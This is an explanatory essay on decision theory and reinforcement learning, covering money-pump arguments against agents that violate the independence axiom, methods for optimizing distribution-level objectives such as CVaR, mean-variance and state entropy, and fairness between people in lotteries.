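| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses both offers | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent accepts both offers | −$1,000 | $998,000 |

The agent is worse off whichever ticket it draws. It is a naive chooser, because it knew about both offers from the start but bought the risky plan without considering that it would later want to change back.

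Gustafsson points out that the Allais preferences alone do not determine what the agent will want at the second stage. Some agents would prefer the gamble at that stage, including the agent in the $2,400 example, who uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p^1.2. The exploiter can reverse the scheme for these agents. Tickets 1 to 89 now pay $1 million each. The agent starts with the risky plan, pays to replace it with the safe one, and pays again to change back.

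### Hammond's theorem

The pump works because the agent's later choice departs from its plan. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that two conditions together imply the independence axiom: dynamic consistency, which rules out all such departures, and forward-looking choice, which means considering only what is still possible. With some technical assumptions, these conditions also imply that the agent maximizes expected utility, as Johanna Thoma explains in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018).

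The core of the proof uses a tree with one chance event and one choice. With probability p, the agent chooses between A and B; otherwise it receives C. Suppose the agent would prefer A to B if there were no earlier stage.

1. By forward-looking choice, the agent takes A if it reaches the choice, whatever p and C are.
2. By dynamic consistency, it must therefore have preferred the plan to take A at the start.
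3. The two plans amount to the lotteries pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C, so the agent must prefer the first of these to the second.

If the agent is indifferent between A and B, either choice is acceptable when the time comes, so both plans must be equally good beforehand. Since p and C could be anything, the agent's preferences satisfy independence.

The third step also assumes that the agent values a plan by the overall probabilities of its final outcomes and doesn't care when it learns the outcome. This assumption is false for an agent that uses nested CVaR, so such an agent can be both forward-looking and dynamically consistent without satisfying independence.

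An agent that keeps the assumption and violates independence must give up one of Hammond's two main conditions. The resolute chooser gives up forward-looking choice. The naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency, so it can lose money on the two offers above. A sophisticated chooser carries out the plan it adopts, but it also lacks dynamic consistency in Hammond's sense because it does not adopt the plan it ranks highest.

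### Paying to remove an option

A sophisticated chooser would refuse the first of the two offers because it predicts that it would pay to change back, so buying the risky plan would only cost it money. But other offers can exploit its foresight.

The agent that maximizes mean minus variance is an example. When Situation 1 pays 10, it prefers (10, 10), which scores 10, but it expects to take the 13 in Situation 2, which would lower the score to 9.25. If someone offers to withdraw the 13 in advance for a fee of 0.5, the agent accepts, because (9.5, 9.5) scores 9.5. It could have had 10 in both situations for free by declining the offer and then turning down the 13.

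Gustafsson uses the same structure against any agent that prefers A to B on their own but reverses this preference when each is mixed with C. In the Allais case, the agent starts with the risky plan, and tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing. If its ticket is one of the last eleven, it can later swap the gamble for a guaranteed $1 million for free. It knows it would accept, but for now it prefers the risky plan, so it pays $1,000 to cancel the later offer. It ends up with the risky plan minus $1,000, although it could have kept it for free by refusing both offers.

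Another of Gustafsson's pumps requires no assumption about what the agent would prefer after learning that its ticket is one of the last eleven. A fair coin decides which of the two Allais problems the agent faces. If it lands heads, tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing and the agent holds the safe plan. If it lands tails, those tickets pay $1 million each and the agent holds the risky plan. After the coin lands but before the ticket is drawn, the exploiter offers to switch the agent to the other plan for $2,000.

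With the usual Allais preferences, the agent would accept either way. But the switches achieve nothing overall:

| Final payoff, before fees | If the agent never switches | If it switches after either result |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| $1 million | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Nothing | 45 per cent | 45 per cent |

The agent can foresee before the toss that it will pay $2,000 for the same chances it already has. If the exploiter offers to cancel the later offers for $1,000, the agent will accept. Its acceptance requires only that it prefer losing $1,000 to losing $2,000 when the chances of every prize are the same. Gustafsson notes that Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle than this one.

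### Refusing free information

The same foresight can lead an agent to avoid news. In the two-stage $2,400 example with r(p) = p^1.2, the certain payment is worth 2,400 before any news and the plan to gamble is worth about 2,397.7, but the agent will prefer the gamble if it learns that its ticket is one of the first 34.

Now suppose someone offers to tell the agent, before it chooses, whether its ticket is one of the first 34, and to pay it $2 for listening. A sophisticated chooser expects that it would then gamble, so it values the offer at about 2,399.7. This is less than 2,400, so it declines the offer. It could have had $2,402 whichever ticket it drew if it had listened and still taken the certain payment.

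An expected-utility maximizer never has this reason to avoid news. It can still act as it would have without the news, and any change it makes raises its overall expected utility. News can still do harm in other ways, by causing distress or changing how other people behave. A resolute chooser has no such reason either, because it trusts itself to take the certain payment after hearing the news.

The nested CVaR agent can prefer not to receive news even when it has no decision to make. An early hint lowered the value it assigned to a 50% chance of winning 10 from 3.33 to 2.22, so it would pay up to 1.11 to avoid the hint, even though the hint doesn't change its overall chance of winning. Whether the agent would be paying for nothing depends on whether it is reasonable to care about when news arrives.

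In 2015, the philosopher Rachael Briggs used a similar choice between news and ignorance to argue against Buchak's theory. Briggs's agent, Rhoda, turns down a small bonus that comes with news because she knows how she would act on the news. A different series of choices, each available to Rhoda, would have left her better off in every case. Briggs concludes that a sophisticated Rhoda chooses a dominated strategy and is therefore irrational.

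Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy when another available strategy does better in every case, but she denies that the better strategy is available to a sophisticated Rhoda. When Rhoda decides whether to hear the news, she cannot also decide what she will do afterwards. Her later self will make that choice, and she can influence it only as she might influence another person's, for example by offering rewards or removing options.

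Buchak compares the case to a game between two people. In the $2,400 example, the earlier self decides whether to hear the news, and the later self decides what to do if the ticket is one of the first 34. The table gives the value of each combination from the earlier self's point of view.

| | Later self takes the certain payment | Later self gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes the news and $2 | 2,402 | about 2,399.7 |
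| Earlier self declines | 2,400 | 2,400 |

The earlier self declines because it expects the later self to gamble. Both would have been better off if the earlier self had accepted and the later self had taken the certain payment. But when two people end up with a result that is worse for both, most game theorists do not conclude that either acted irrationally, because each did the best they could given what the other would do. Buchak thinks that anyone who regards a person as a series of separate selves should say the same about Rhoda. Those who think a person is more unified have a reason to prefer resolute choice, which avoids the loss. Buchak concedes that a theorist who accepts sophisticated choice and thinks it irrational to end up with a dominated strategy must reject her theory.

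Gustafsson answers a similar defence of cyclic preferences by separating the agent's choice from its preferences. The choice may be reasonable, given what the agent expects to do later. But he is criticizing the agent's own preferences, which prevent it from getting the better result. His answer weakens the comparison with two people, who can have conflicting aims without either having defective preferences. It doesn't settle whether we should judge Rhoda's preferences by the result for her whole life or by how well each choice serves her at the time.

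The original version of *On The Independence Axiom* described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps because they never adopt a plan they will abandon. Elliott Thornley objected that, on the usual definition, an agent that pays for something it could have kept for free has been pumped, even if it never reverses a trade. The author agreed and added a correction saying that foresight protects an agent from buying something and then paying to undo the purchase, but not from paying in advance to restrain itself.

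### Acting against a present preference

A resolute chooser keeps the risky plan by refusing the later offer when it comes, so it doesn't have to pay anyone to cancel that offer. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how an agent might do this and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

On the most direct account, the agent would prefer to accept the offer but follows its plan anyway. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because a preference that takes everything into account already reflects everything that matters to the agent. The plan was worth adopting because it was better than the alternatives at the time, but that reason no longer applies once the agent prefers an alternative.

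The agent might instead change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants to accept. Gustafsson replies that this concedes the argument, because an agent's original preferences were flawed if it has to replace them to avoid exploitation. He takes the same view of evidence that people do not let themselves be exploited indefinitely. If they changed their preferences to stop the losses, he thinks they learned that their original preferences were flawed.

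It also does not help to say that adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. This assumes the agent can bind itself at the start, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast, and the original problem did not include that option. An exploiter could also describe a case in which binding oneself is possible but too expensive to be worthwhile.

The most promising account for objectives defined over whole distributions is that the agent cares about how it reached an outcome, and so really prefers to keep to its plan. Machina's agent cares in this way because it counts risks that did not come true. Gustafsson compares this to caring about sunk costs. He sees no reason why the lost chance of drawing another ticket should matter once the agent learns that its ticket is one of the last eleven. Machina's example of the mother with one treat does not persuade him, because he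 redescribes the outcomes, much as Fallenstein does with the parent's car.

The comparison with sunk costs is plausible for a single lottery ticket but much less so for a bank that wants equal approval rates or a robot that should visit every part of a building. The other loans and visits in their distributions are real events that still matter when the bank or robot makes its next decision.

*On The Independence Axiom* replies to Gustafsson that an agent maximizing long-run growth always prefers to carry out the strategy with the best growth rate over the whole series, so it neither acts against its preferences nor changes them. But this agent, the Kelly bettor, is a poor test of resolute choice because it never needed to be resolute. The reply works better for Machina's agent, whose ranking of whole distributions also stays the same. That agent's later options, however, look different if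 it considers only what is still possible, so Gustafsson can again ask why outcomes that are no longer possible should matter.

*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) takes a position between these two. It accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires an agent to be resolute, arguing that rationality applies to each action separately, not to a whole series of them. On this view, it is also doubtful that being exploitable proves an agent irrational.

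### Thoma's dilemma

Thoma argues that these disputes persist because the two sides have different ideas of what it means for an agent to do badly by its own standards. Instrumental rationality is about choosing good means to one's ends. An agent may want certain outcomes, such as money, and also prefer some distributions of outcomes to others. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, she asks whether this second kind of preference is one of the agent's ends or only a way of pursuing the outcomes it wants.

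Suppose preferences about the spread of outcomes are ends in themselves. If the spread that is still possible matters, the agent does nothing wrong by abandoning its plan, because the new choice serves its ends at that moment. If the spread that was possible at the start matters, the agent should keep to its plan, and it is no longer required to choose in a forward-looking way. Each view supports one of Hammond's conditions and undermines the other. If both kinds of preference counted as ends, the agent would have a conflict to manage, but this would not give it a reason to adopt preferences that don't conflict.

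This view also makes it hard to criticize an agent for accepting a sure loss. Thoma describes someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. The person could add extra candy without giving anything up, but only if the friend on the left wins. Someone who wants both friends to have equally good chances might refuse, even though the extra candy would help one friend without hurting the other. If equal chances are an end in themselves, refusing is not a mistake.

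If only outcomes are ends, paying to remove an option is a real failure, because the agent ends up with less money in every case. But the agent is also free to take more than one attitude to risk. Thoma imagines the Cookie Monster, who cares only about how many cookies it eats, deciding whether to give up 40 cookies for a 50% chance of 100. Either choice seems reasonable. So when the Allais agent learns that its ticket is one of the last eleven, it can keep the gamble even though it leans towards the certain million, because both options are reasonable ways to pursue money. It then doesn't need to pay anyone to restrain it.

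So either the behaviour is not irrational, or the agent can avoid it without changing its preferences. Thoma concludes that satisfying independence is one good way to avoid a sure loss, but not the only one. Gustafsson would reject the second option, since he thinks it is irrational to act against a preference that takes everything into account. Thoma's answer is that if outcomes are all that matter, an agent can rationally act against a leaning towards one of two reasonable gambles.

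### An inconsistency without a loss

The philosopher Brian Weatherson criticizes theories like Buchak's without relying on exploitation. His *single-choice principle* applies to problems in which the agent makes only one real choice. Under this principle, if it is rational to plan to do something at a certain point, it must also be rational to do it once that point is reached. He treats "What should I do if this turns out to be true?" and "This is true, so what should I do?" as the same question. He argues that Buchak's formula can satisfy the principle only if r(p) = p, which makes it the expected utility formula.

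In the two-stage version of the $2,400 example, an agent that applies Buchak's formula again after the news breaks this principle, because it plans to take the certain payment and then gambles. But it pays no fee, and on 33 of the first 34 tickets it ends up with $100 more than it planned. Weatherson acknowledges that breaking the principle leads to no sure loss, only to what he considers an inconsistency. An agent that cares about whole distributions can deny that it is inconsistent, because it compares lotteries over all 100 tickets when it plans and over 34 of them after the news, so its answers need not match.

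### Who can be exploited

The table shows how three agents that violate independence respond to the main offers. In the first two columns, the agent has the Allais preferences and tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing. After learning that its ticket is one of the last eleven, the agent would prefer the certain million.

| Chooser | Sale of the risky plan, then a paid change back | Fee to cancel a later offer | $2 to hear news before choosing |
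|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays both times and is worse off in every case | Declines, then abandons its plan | Takes the $2, then gambles |
| Sophisticated | Declines | Pays for a plan it could have kept for free | Declines and ends up $2 worse off than it could have been |
| Resolute | Pays once and keeps the plan it wanted | Declines and keeps its plan | Takes the $2 and the certain payment |

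Naive and sophisticated choosers who violate independence can therefore suffer a sure loss, but not every agent who violates it can. Machina's agent is as safe as the resolute chooser because it applies the same ranking to the same whole distributions at every stage. Money pumps also don't work on an agent that cares only about the entropy of its outputs, because no payment would matter to it.

The losses in these examples are small because a sophisticated chooser never pays more than the difference it sees between two plans. The mean-minus-variance agent would pay at most 0.75 to have the 13 withdrawn, and the agent in the $2,400 example would pay at most about $2.33 to avoid the news. Cyclic preferences can lead to much larger losses. Gustafsson describes a single series of offers that leads an agent with such preferences, even one with perfect foresight, to pay more than $1 million for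 something it already had.

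## How to optimize an objective that does not decompose

Resolute choosers and agents that follow Machina escape these losses because they choose a whole policy and keep to it. But the best policy can be hard to find, because 40 situations with two possible acts in each allow about a trillion deterministic policies. An expected-utility maximizer that can choose separately in each situation needs only 40 comparisons, while an agent with a distribution-level objective needs another way to avoid checking every policy.

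### Searching for a threshold

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott found such a way for CVaR in 2011. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, build on their method, which relies on this formula for CVaR at level α:

CVaR(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[max(b − X, 0)] }

The expectation is the average shortfall below a threshold b, and the best b separates the worst fraction α of cases from the rest. The agent can therefore fix b, find the policy with the smallest average shortfall, and repeat this for other values of b. While b is fixed, an outcome's shortfall doesn't depend on the other outcomes, so finding the policy is an ordinary expected utility problem.

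In the earlier coin example, tails gives 0, heads gives a choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 3 or 10, and α is 0.75.

| Threshold b | Average shortfall after heads, sure 4 | Average shortfall after heads, 3 or 10 | Better act | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Tie | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | Sure 4 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 or 10 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 or 10 | 1.00 |

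The best threshold is 4, which gives the plan to take the sure 4, with a CVaR of 1.33. If the agent keeps this threshold after heads, it still takes the sure 4. As in Gul and Lantto's compromise, the agent carries one number forward, but here that number is the edge of the tail rather than the value of the plan. The search for the best threshold has to cover a wide range because every threshold from 5 to 10 gives a value of exactly 1. An agent that started at 7 and tried only small changes would find no improvement.

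When rewards arrive over several steps, the agent also needs to know how much it has collected so far. Ávila Pires and colleagues add a running total, called the *stock*, to the state. It starts at −b and grows with each reward, so its final value is the margin above or below the threshold b. If later rewards count for less, the agent divides the stock by the discount factor after each step. For example, a reward of 3 towards a threshold of 4 leaves the agent 1 short, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it needs 1.11 from the next step to reach the threshold.

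Trying thresholds at intervals of ε, with an inner policy within ε of the best, provably gives a CVaR within 4ε of the best possible. The user still has to choose a range wide enough to contain the right threshold.

A similar search works for mean minus variance. The variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number, so

E[X] − Var(X) = max over c of E[X − (X − c)²]

With c fixed, the expression in brackets is Machina's local score. In the money example where Situation 1 pays 10, the average score is highest when c is 10. That value leads the agent to take the 10, so the search finds the right plan.

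### Why variance is still hard

The running total can take a very large number of values, and *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) shows that this is a serious obstacle. In the paper's example, an agent faces a coin toss and ends with 0 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the agent goes through a list of whole numbers and adds or subtracts each one. Its total has zero variance only if the total after heads is also 0, which requires splitting the list into two groups with the same sum. If the list is 3, 5 and 8, the agent can add 3 and 5 and subtract 8.

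Splitting a long list of large numbers this way is a standard *NP-hard* problem. No algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the input unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given mean without exceeding a given variance is therefore NP-hard too.

The difficulty here comes from the size of the rewards. If every reward is a whole number between −100 and 100 and there are 20 steps, the running total has at most 4,001 possible values, few enough for a computer to handle. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms that approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance in time polynomial in the largest reward, the number of steps and the precision required. They found no such algorithm for the exact answer, except in special cases such as zero variance.

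An agent that can't see its running total faces a harder problem, even if every reward is 1 or −1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this with a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The agent starts at a random clause and picks one of its three conditions, receiving 1 if the condition says "true" and −1 if it says "false". It then moves to a state for that variable, where it must choose 1 or −1 to bring its total back to 0. An agent that sees its total can cancel the earlier reward. Without the total, it must make the same choice in a variable's state whichever clause it came from, so guaranteeing a total of 0 requires finding a single assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause, which is NP-hard.

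An agent that can see its running total can also behave strangely. Suppose a coin flip pays 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. An agent that must avoid all variance takes the 1 if the coin paid 0 and refuses it if the coin paid 1, so its total is always 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that such an agent may deliberately seek losses after unexpectedly large early gains.

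According to *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025), mean-variance optimization still lacks an efficient general method when rewards accumulate over a fixed number of steps, as they usually do in inventory management and multi-period investing.

### Storing the whole distribution

Ordinary dynamic programming stores one number for each state. Ávila Pires and colleagues instead store the whole distribution of future rewards for each combination of state and running total. Their *distributional dynamic programming* works like this:

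1. Start with any guess for the distributions.
2. For each act, combine the immediate reward with the stored distribution for the state and running total that follow.
3. Add the current running total to the result, score it with the objective, and store the distribution produced by the best act.
4. Repeat. In a problem with n steps, n rounds are enough.

This works only if the objective meets two conditions. It must be *indifferent to mixtures*, meaning that if one set of distributions is at least as good as another from every starting point, it remains so when the starting point is random. And multiplying all payoffs by the discount factor must never reverse a ranking. The researchers prove that if either condition fails, then in some problems an agent that already stores the optimal distributions can still choose a bad act.

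CVaR fails the first condition, as its reversal in the coin example shows. The method can therefore maximize CVaR only through the threshold search, which replaces CVaR with an expected utility.

An agent that wants its total to be 0 in half of its runs and 1 in the other half also fails. Always getting 0 and always getting 1 are equally far from this target, but an even mixture of the two matches it exactly. A running total doesn't help, because it doesn't record what would have happened in other runs.

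With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the method can optimize any expected utility. Without the running total, it could optimize only linear and exponential utilities, as Marthe and colleagues found. It can also optimize at least one objective that is not an expected utility. That objective equals 1 if a negative total is impossible and 0 otherwise. For discounted problems with no fixed end, the guarantees also require that small changes in the distribution never cause large changes in value. Only expected utilities meet all the conditions in that case, and the researchers leave open whether the method can optimize objectives that don't meet them.

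The main practical benefit is that one trained agent can pursue many targets. Ávila Pires and colleagues built a neural-network version and trained it to bring its total as close as possible to a number given at the start. In a small grid with one rewarding and one penalizing cell, the agent averaged 6.95 when the target was 7 and −7.87 when it was −8. In 25-second games of Pong, it averaged within about a quarter of a point of each target from −4 to 2, but only 2.26 when the target was 4.

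The Pong agent needed practice with varied running totals. The ball's movement doesn't depend on the total, so the researchers could replace the totals in recorded games with random ones and train on the altered records. They couldn't reproduce the results without this step. In a separate test with CVaR, the agent became more cautious as the CVaR level fell, as intended, but it sometimes collected nothing. Errors in its estimates had made every action look equally good, so it wandered at random while discounting made its target harder to reach.

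### Following the slope

Another approach works for objectives that depend on how a policy divides its time between states, such as the entropy of a robot's visits to different rooms. It treats the occupancy measure itself as the thing to choose. In the undiscounted form that *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses, the long-run shares d(s, a) must satisfy a balance equation for every state s′:

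Σₐ d(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) · d(s, a)

The left side is the share of time spent in s′, and the right side is how often the agent arrives there. Expected reward is linear in these shares, so finding the best ones is a linear program, a standard problem that can be solved efficiently. Entropy is *concave*, which means that the entropy of a mixture of two distributions is at least the weighted average of their entropies. Any local maximum over the possible shares is therefore a global one, and finding it is also a standard problem. The agent then takes act a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total share of s.

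This direct method requires exact knowledge of the environment and a manageable number of states. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, avoid both requirements by turning the problem into a series of ordinary ones. Suppose the agent's current policy visits state s with frequency d(s), and it moves a small fraction η of its time to another policy with frequencies d′(s). The entropy H then changes by approximately

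η · Σₛ [d′(s) − d(s)] · ∂H/∂d(s), where ∂H/∂d(s) = −log d(s) − 1

The −1 makes no difference because both sets of frequencies add up to 1. The best policy to add is therefore the one with the highest average score when each visit to s scores

r(s) = −log d(s)

Rarer states score higher. The scores stay fixed during the search, so any standard reinforcement-learning method can find a policy that maximizes them. The agent then adds that policy to its mixture, measures the new state frequencies and calculates new scores.

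For example, an agent moves between three rooms in a row, A, B and C. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring room. Its starting policy spends 70 per cent of its time in A, 20 per cent in B and 10 per cent in C, and each round gives the new policy a weight of 0.2. The scores below use base-2 logarithms, so entropy is in bits.

| Stage | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share of time | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
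| Score | 0.51 | 2.32 | 3.32 | |
| Share after round 1 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1.41 |
| Score | 0.84 | 2.64 | 1.84 | |
| Share after round 2 | 0.448 | 0.328 | 0.224 | 1.53 |
| Score | 1.16 | 1.61 | 2.16 | |

C has the highest score at first, so the best new policy goes to C and stays there. After round 1, B is the rarest room and has the highest score. After round 2, C has the highest score again. The entropy approaches its maximum of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

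These scores are Machina's local utility function for entropy, so they are reliable only for small changes. If the agent had moved entirely to C in round 1, its entropy would have dropped to 0. The small weight on each new policy prevents this.

When the agent visits all three rooms equally, each room has a score of 1.58. With those scores, staying in A forever earns the same average score as visiting the rooms evenly, although its entropy is 0. The agent therefore can't use the final scores to decide which policy to follow. A fixed rule that assigns one move to each room can't produce even visits either, because the agent would end up staying in one room or going back and forth between two.

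The agent can solve this by randomizing. In A and C it tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or move to B, and in B it tosses a coin to choose between A and C. In the long run, it spends a third of its time in each room. An agent with memory can instead repeat the sequence A, A, B, C, C, B.

Hazan and colleagues prove that their method comes within ε of the best value for any smooth, concave objective, in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth enough, because the score of an unvisited state is infinite. So they add a small constant to each frequency before taking the logarithm, and the number of rounds needed for the guarantee then grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

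Estimating the frequencies is a separate problem. According to *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), an agent that reuses old data must correct for the difference between its current policy and the ones that generated the data. Errors in the estimated frequencies also affect the scores, and therefore the estimated value of each act. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) considers any objective that is a differentiable function of the occupancy measure. Such an objective has a slope, but if it isn't concave, following the slope may lead to a local maximum that is not the global one.

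### One run or many

In the room example, the agent picks one of the mixture's policies at the start of a run and follows it throughout, so in some runs it goes to C and never leaves. With an even mixture of "stay in A", "stay in B" and "stay in C", the distribution of room visits pooled over many runs would have maximum entropy, but the distribution within each run would have an entropy of 0.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) separates the many-run objective from the single-run objective. If d is the record of visits in one run and F is the objective, the many-run version is F(E[d]) and the single-run version is E[F(d)]. The two are equal when F is linear, as it is for ordinary rewards. When F is the entropy, the single-run value is never higher than the many-run value.

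The coin-tossing policy shows how large the gap can be. If the starting room is random, the policy produces 96 equally likely six-step paths, and the average share of time in each room is one third. But only 10 of those paths visit each room twice, and the average entropy of a path is about 1.18 bits. An agent with memory can achieve 1.58 bits in every run, for example by visiting A, A, B, B, C, C.

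Mutti and colleagues found the same pattern in a three-state test with six steps. The policy that was best for a single run used memory, did not randomize and always visited the states evenly. The policy that was best on average over many runs randomized in every state and sometimes visited them unevenly. They also prove that an agent that optimizes the many-run version but gets only n runs loses at most an amount proportional to 1/√n. This bound is loosest when n is 1, as for a robot that trains in a simulator and then does its job once.

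The right version depends on what the objective is for. A company with 300 cleaning robots may not mind if each one stays in a single room, as long as the fleet covers the building, but the owner of one robot wants it to visit every room.

If an outcome is the complete record of a run, as Fallenstein's definition allows, the single-run version is ordinary expected utility. Mutti and colleagues solve it by adding the full history to the state and giving a reward of F(d) at the end, but with three rooms and 20 steps there are about 3.5 billion possible histories. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, prove that finding the best policy for the entropy of a single run is NP-hard. Treating the whole run as the outcome restores expected utility but makes the computation harder. The many-run version violates independence,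 but it is a standard concave problem.

### What a reward function can express

Developers often try to avoid these methods by writing a reward function that leads to the behaviour they want. Skalse and Abate point out that every policy that depends only on the current state and doesn't randomize is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives 1 for following the policy and 0 for departing from it. But whoever writes this reward must already know the right policy. The reward also ranks imperfect policies by how often they agree with the right one, rather than by how well they serve the objective.

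Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. Their theorem on weighted sums shows that, except in trivial cases, no single reward can do this when the objective is to maximize one reward and use another only to break ties, to maximize one reward once another has reached a required minimum, or to meet as many of several targets as possible.

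A similar limit applies to curved utility functions of the total reward, except in tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. There, the state already determines the running total, so a reward based on the state can express the utility function. Designing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, however, and it would not have the same effect in a different one.

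Adding the running total to the state removes this limit in many cases. Ávila Pires and colleagues give a general recipe, which without discounting is

reward = f(new total) − f(old total)

These rewards add up to f(final total) − f(initial total), so maximizing their expected sum maximizes the expected utility of the final total. With square-root utility, a gain of 11 earns a reward of 3.32 if the agent had nothing before, and 0.54 if it already had 100. The researchers also prove that no reward of this kind can represent an objective that isn't an expected utility.

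Skalse and Abate identify another kind of task that is hard to express with a reward function, one that depends on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is the instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting point. In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalize them. But no single reward function works in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

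For trade-offs that vary smoothly with each party's expected reward, Skalse and Abate suggest gradient ascent, which amounts to using a weighted sum whose weights change with the policy. In Garrabrant's example of a couple, the plan of California if possible and Boston otherwise gives Alice an expected utility of 0.40 and Bob 0.88. The gradient of the product of their expected utilities gives Alice a weight of 0.88 and Bob a weight of 0.40, so a gain for Alice counts 2.2 times as much as an equal gain for Bob. Changing the fallback to Atlanta raises her expected utility by 0.12 and lowers his by 0.06, which is an improvement under these weights.

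## Fairness between people and between groups

In Garrabrant's example, the weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities change with the plan because the objective is meant to be fair to both. Caring about a whole distribution is easiest to defend when the distribution describes how different people fare, because the result affects all of them.

### One treat and two children

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that an impartial planner who meets two conditions must value a lottery at a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, which makes the planner a kind of utilitarian. The first condition is that the planner's ranking of lotteries, like each person's own ranking, satisfies the axioms of expected utility. The second is that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

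The second condition means that the planner's value V depends only on the individual expected utilities U₁, …, Uₙ. When the planner mixes two lotteries, each Uᵢ becomes an average of its values under the two lotteries, and by the first condition so does V. This is possible only if V is a weighted sum of the Uᵢ, plus perhaps a constant.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper, Diamond (1967) objected to the first condition. *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, by Bradley and Stefánsson, presents his case as a choice between giving an indivisible good to Robbie, giving it to Bobbie, and tossing a fair coin to decide who gets it.

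| Choice | Who gets it on heads | Who gets it on tails | Robbie's chance | Bobbie's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Robbie | Robbie | Robbie | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to Bobbie | Bobbie | Bobbie | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Bobbie | Robbie | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If both would benefit equally and have equal weights, the weighted sum is the same in every row. Many people still prefer the toss because it gives both a chance. This preference also violates a very weak condition that Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance, under which two options are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands.

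Machina used a similar story to defend agents who remember risks that did not come true. In the version retold in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002), a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin asks for another, and his mother replies that he has had his chance. If she considered only what is still possible, she would have to agree to toss again, since she prefers a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat.

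Bradley and Stefánsson explain that a second toss would be unfair because, if the mother tossed again whenever Abigail won, Benjamin's overall chance would be three quarters and Abigail's one quarter. In their view, a chance is a benefit in itself, and a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. For example, if a chance p is worth √p, giving the treat to one child is worth 1 and tossing for it is worth about 1.41. Once the mother has given each child a half-chance, ignoring the result would take that benefit away.

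This account lets a planner keep to a coin toss even when doing so wastes something. Suppose the planner can either give a third child the whole treat or toss a coin between the other two and give the winner all but a crumb. Once the coin has landed, giving the whole treat to the third child would still waste less. Bradley and Stefánsson think that a planner who valued the equal chances enough to toss the coin should still give the treat to the winner. They do not extend this defence to the Allais choices. Someone who wants to avoid risk can still do so after the first stage of the draw by taking the certain million, whatever else might have happened, so Bradley and Stefánsson expect that person to plan to take it.

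A planner who cares about fairness also has a good reason to refuse free information. The mother must decide which child gets heads before she sees how the coin landed, because otherwise she would be choosing between the children herself.

It is less clear that Benjamin gained anything from a toss he lost. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation, proposed by the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen, that the winner owns the treat once the coin has landed. This fits how some parents use coins. *Buy-in Before Randomization* (jefftk, 2022) describes tossing a coin only after both children have agreed to accept the result, because otherwise the loser comes up with reasons why the toss was unfair.

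As with the parent's car, a defender of expected utility can count the fair procedure as part of the outcome. This reply suits the explanation based on an agreement between the children better than the one based on a bare half-chance, because Fallenstein's definition lets an outcome include the agreement, which is a fact about the world, but not the bare chance. Bradley and Stefánsson don't take sides on whether to re-describe the outcomes or give up State Dominance, since the mother acts the same way on either approach.

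### Fair chances and fair results

A planner can care about equality in people's chances or in what they end up with. Using the lowest payoff as a simple measure of how fairly a scheme treats two people, the two concerns are

fairness of chances = min(E[u₁], E[u₂])

fairness of results = E[min(u₁, u₂)]

where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's payoffs.

| Scheme | Fairness of chances | Fairness of results |
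|---|---|---|
| One person gets 10 for certain, the other 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin decides who gets 10, and the other gets 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A coin decides whether both get 10 or both get 0 | 5 | 5 |

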